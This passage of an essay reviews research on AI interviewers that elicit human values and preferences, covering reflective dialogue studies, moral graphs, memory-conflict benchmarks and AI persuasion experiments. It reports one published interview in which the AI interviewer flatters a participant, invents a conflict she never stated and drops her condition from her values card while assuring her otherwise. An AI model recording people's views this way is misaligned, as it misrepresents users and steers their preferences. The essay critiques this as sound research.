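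The person being interviewed can leave a contradiction unresolved, but can't record that she has done so. The reward model still has to label every new clip respectful or disrespectful. If she revised an explanation, the conversation contains both versions, and the language model has to infer which one applies. The prompt also includes the system's guess about her rule, so a guess she corrected only vaguely may still influence the result.

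### Did the dialogue help?

Blair and colleagues tested the system with 30 people from the University of Waterloo. Twenty-one defined respect in the orchard game. The other nine decided what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when it must hit one of two groups. To save time, the researchers let each person go back to the first examples only once. Seven of the 21 and one of the nine did so. The dialogue took 16 to 18 minutes on average.

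Afterwards, participants labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers used 20 of these to test the models. The main comparison was with a language model that received the participants' explained examples without the reflective part of the dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels per person:

| Model | What it learned from | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 4 or 6 examples per person, plus reflection | 68% | 65% |
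| No reflection | 4 or 6 examples per person | 59% | 53% |
| A network for each person | 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everyone | 30 labels per person | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect average the accuracy on respectful clips and the accuracy on disrespectful clips, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The networks for the car dilemmas received a list of features, such as how many people were in each group. When given pictures instead, the individual networks scored 67% and the shared network scored 77%.

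The advantage over the model without reflection is well supported for respect (p = 0.002) but less so for the car dilemmas (p = 0.05), where the difference is two or three of the 20 test scenarios per person. The dialogue needed few examples, but thirty labels gave considerably better predictions of people's answers to the dilemmas. The language model was GPT-4 Turbo according to the 2024 account and GPT-3.5 according to the 2025 account. Both are far behind current models, so the same dialogue might now produce better predictions.

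A more serious problem is that participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue. Suppose someone begins by judging only whether the agent stays in its orchard. The system suggests garbage, she decides garbage matters too, and she labels the test clips accordingly. According to the 2024 account, the model without reflection used only explanations from before that step, so it has no information about garbage. It will do worse on the test even if it captured her original view perfectly. The nine-point gain could therefore mean that the system understood better what people wanted or that the dialogue changed what they wanted.

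The interviews suggest that some of it came from participants changing their views. At least five of the 21 said the system's guesses and suggestions had affected their definition of respect, either by narrowing it or by leading them to consider something new. Blair and colleagues count this as a success because they think people in unfamiliar situations construct their preferences instead of recalling them. They also note that the dialogue helped with the car dilemmas, where people's opinions seemed more fixed. This would mean that reflection also helps people explain views they already hold, but nine participants are too few to support a firm conclusion.

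The experiment could have separated these effects by having people label some scenarios before the dialogue as well. If the reflective model also predicted those earlier labels better, it would have learned something about the views people started with.

### When one value is wiser than another

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) use a language model to interview people about the values behind their answers, then ask them whether one value is wiser than another in a particular context. The results form a *moral graph*, which links each value to ones people judged wiser. The graph is meant to combine many people's values into a guide for training language models, but the same method of resolving clashes could also apply to one person.

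In one study, GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about how a chatbot should answer one of three questions. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone asking which weapons the January 6th rioters had used. If a participant replied with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good thing the slogan protected, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. GPT-4 then wrote a *values card*, a short list of what the person pays attention to when choosing. Participants could ask for changes to their card. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

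In their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if she no longer needs the other value there once she has learned to choose by the wiser one. The wiser value may clarify what mattered about the other or balance it against something else. On the parenting question, participants agreed that someone who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser, because both are ways to reach a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity is more effective. They did not rank igniting curiosity against a healthy family environment, because moving between those means caring about something different.

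A conflict between two values can also disappear once it is clear when each comes first. Someone who values both honesty and tact may put honesty first when a friend asks about a business plan, and tact first when the friend is grieving. Preferring one flat only if the job involves a daily commute resolves a conflict in the same way.

A language model groups values that might be wiser versions of each other, and each participant votes on three of the possible changes. The system doesn't search a person's answers for contradictions. Participants can answer "no" or "not sure", which leaves both values in place. Klingefjord and colleagues left conflicts out of the graph when they were unresolved, which happened about 4% of the time, so the graph gives no recommendation for them. They also found one small cycle and ignored the links that formed it. Because the links depend on majority votes,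 the cycle may come from disagreement between people who are each consistent.

Participants read a story, written by GPT-4, about someone who moved from one value to another, and say whether that person became wiser. To write it, GPT-4 first works out what both values were really about, then what the new value clarified, and then how the person's attention changed. This makes the story an argument for the change, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. One way to measure this would be to show another group the reversed story, in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline. If most of them also said that the person had become wiser, the votes would reflect the storytelling more than the values. The reversed story would serve the same purpose as Nielsen and Rehbeck's control rules.

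### An interview that smooths over a conflict

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one complete interview, which shows how a summary can hide a conflict. The participant, a Christian, begins by saying that abortion is murder. When asked about her own experience, she says she once thought she was pregnant, and that she would have had an abortion because she was in college and "more concerned about myself".

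The interviewer tells her that she was "torn between your personal situation and your faith". She hadn't said so, and her account describes someone who had already decided, against the principle she now holds. In her next message she explains that her faith has matured and she is no longer pro-choice, so her judgements don't conflict today. The interviewer responds that she seems to value maturation and reflection. Few people would object to such a flattering description, but she had only said that her opinion had changed.

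The interviewer then presents a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepts it for Christians, but says that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. She has found a conflict between the card's general principle and her judgement about a particular case, and a way to resolve it by limiting the principle to Christians.

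The interviewer doesn't add the condition. It tells her that the card is about her personal values and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, then asks if she is satisfied with the card "as it is". She says no. It repeats that the card concerns ChatGPT's conversations with her, and she replies "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The interviewer thanks her for submitting her value, and the transcript ends without a revised card.

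Its assurance was misleading, because the opening question had asked her how ChatGPT should answer other people. A company might have good reasons not to build a chatbot that supports only Christians, but that would be the company's decision. Her values include the condition, so a record that omits it misstates them. One interview doesn't show how often this happens, but in this case the instruction to let people edit their cards didn't guarantee that they could.

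Merging similar cards could also change a person's meaning. Before showing someone a new card, the program looks for an existing one that seems to express the same value and, if it finds one, shows that instead. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of participants felt well represented by the merged card. That is encouraging, but people in the choice-blindness experiments also approved, and even defended, positions they had just rejected.

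### Contradictions in an assistant's memory

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can collect conflicting judgements from a person without interviewing them. The man who prefers the train when alone and the car with his children might tell it in March that he prefers the train and in July that he prefers the car, without saying who he is travelling with. Research published in 2026 offers several ways to handle such conflicts.

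*AlpsBench* (2026) tests whether assistants resolve preference conflicts by updating outdated memories with new information. *SMMBench* (2026) tests whether they give priority to the updated or more authoritative source. Favoring newer information works for someone who has changed his mind, but in the man's case, the assistant will recommend driving even when he travels alone, and the record of his other preference may be gone.

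*MemConflict* (2026) separates these cases. When a preference has changed over time, the right answer is the latest valid preference, and when it depends on circumstances, the right answer includes those circumstances. Some questions also ask directly whether the history contains incompatible answers. In the remaining conflicts, *MemConflict* treats one of the values as correct. That makes sense for a date of birth, but there may be no correct answer when a person prefers A to B one day and B to A the next.

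*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) focuses on conflicts that the stored memories can't settle. Of its 541 test cases, 193 involve preferences that depend on context and 227 involve sources that contradict each other. The other 121 involve people who go back and forth, for instance by taking up a habit, dropping it and trying again. If the request doesn't indicate which phase the person is in, no single memory can answer it.

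*SubtleMemory* (2026) includes a prompt that requires the assistant to start by requesting clarification if an unresolved conflict affects a recommendation, a purchase or another definite answer. The assistant must not choose a side or a safer alternative instead. To avoid unnecessary questions, the prompt treats multiple interests or constraints as a conflict only if they lead to incompatible answers. This is closer to a reconciliation screen than anything in the interview systems, because the conflict itself triggers the question.

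The assistant first has to find the conflict. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) prompts a language model to judge whether two remembered claims can both be true. This would flag the train and the car, although that conflict is only apparent. It would miss the woman's cycle of three flats, because any two of those judgements are compatible.

All six are research projects, and none of them is evidence of what commercial assistants do when a user's memories conflict.

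### How strongly could an interviewer steer someone?

In the systems described here, the interviewer can influence the answer in several ways. It can suggest a consideration or use wording that favours one side. In the sample message from the orchard game, the agent "steals" apples, while the researchers call the same behaviour "taking" them in their list of features. The interviewer can also describe the person as she would like to be, or summarise two conflicting statements so that they seem to agree.

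The best recent evidence on how much language models can change people's minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

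The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade people of a given position by supplying information, whereas an interviewer is supposed to find out what the person thinks. Much of the systems' advantage over the debaters came from writing more, with an average of 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. An interviewer that asks short questions would lack the advantage of length. But the coached debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points, so short messages can persuade if the writer wants them to.

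The experiments also don't show the effects of leading questions or flattering summaries. They don't cover preferences about a person's own life, where the person may know more of the relevant facts than the model. An interviewer learns a great deal about the person and could use this to tailor its arguments, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes mixed findings on how much more persuasive tailoring makes them.

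Li and colleagues looked for an effect of the interview itself by comparing how often people said yes to each test question after answering GPT-4's questions and after writing a paragraph on their own. They found no shift. This comparison is more relevant than the persuasion experiments, but it can't rule out much. With 20 to 30 people for each method and topic, a shift of ten percentage points on a single question could easily go unnoticed. The averages could also stay the same if the interview pushed some people towards yes and others towards no, as it might if each person received different questions.

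A better test would vary what the interviewer suggests. In the orchard game, researchers could randomly assign participants to hear about either garbage or time spent in other orchards, then have everyone label the same clips. If each group's labels depended more on the feature it had heard about, the suggestions would have shaped the preferences that the reward model learned.
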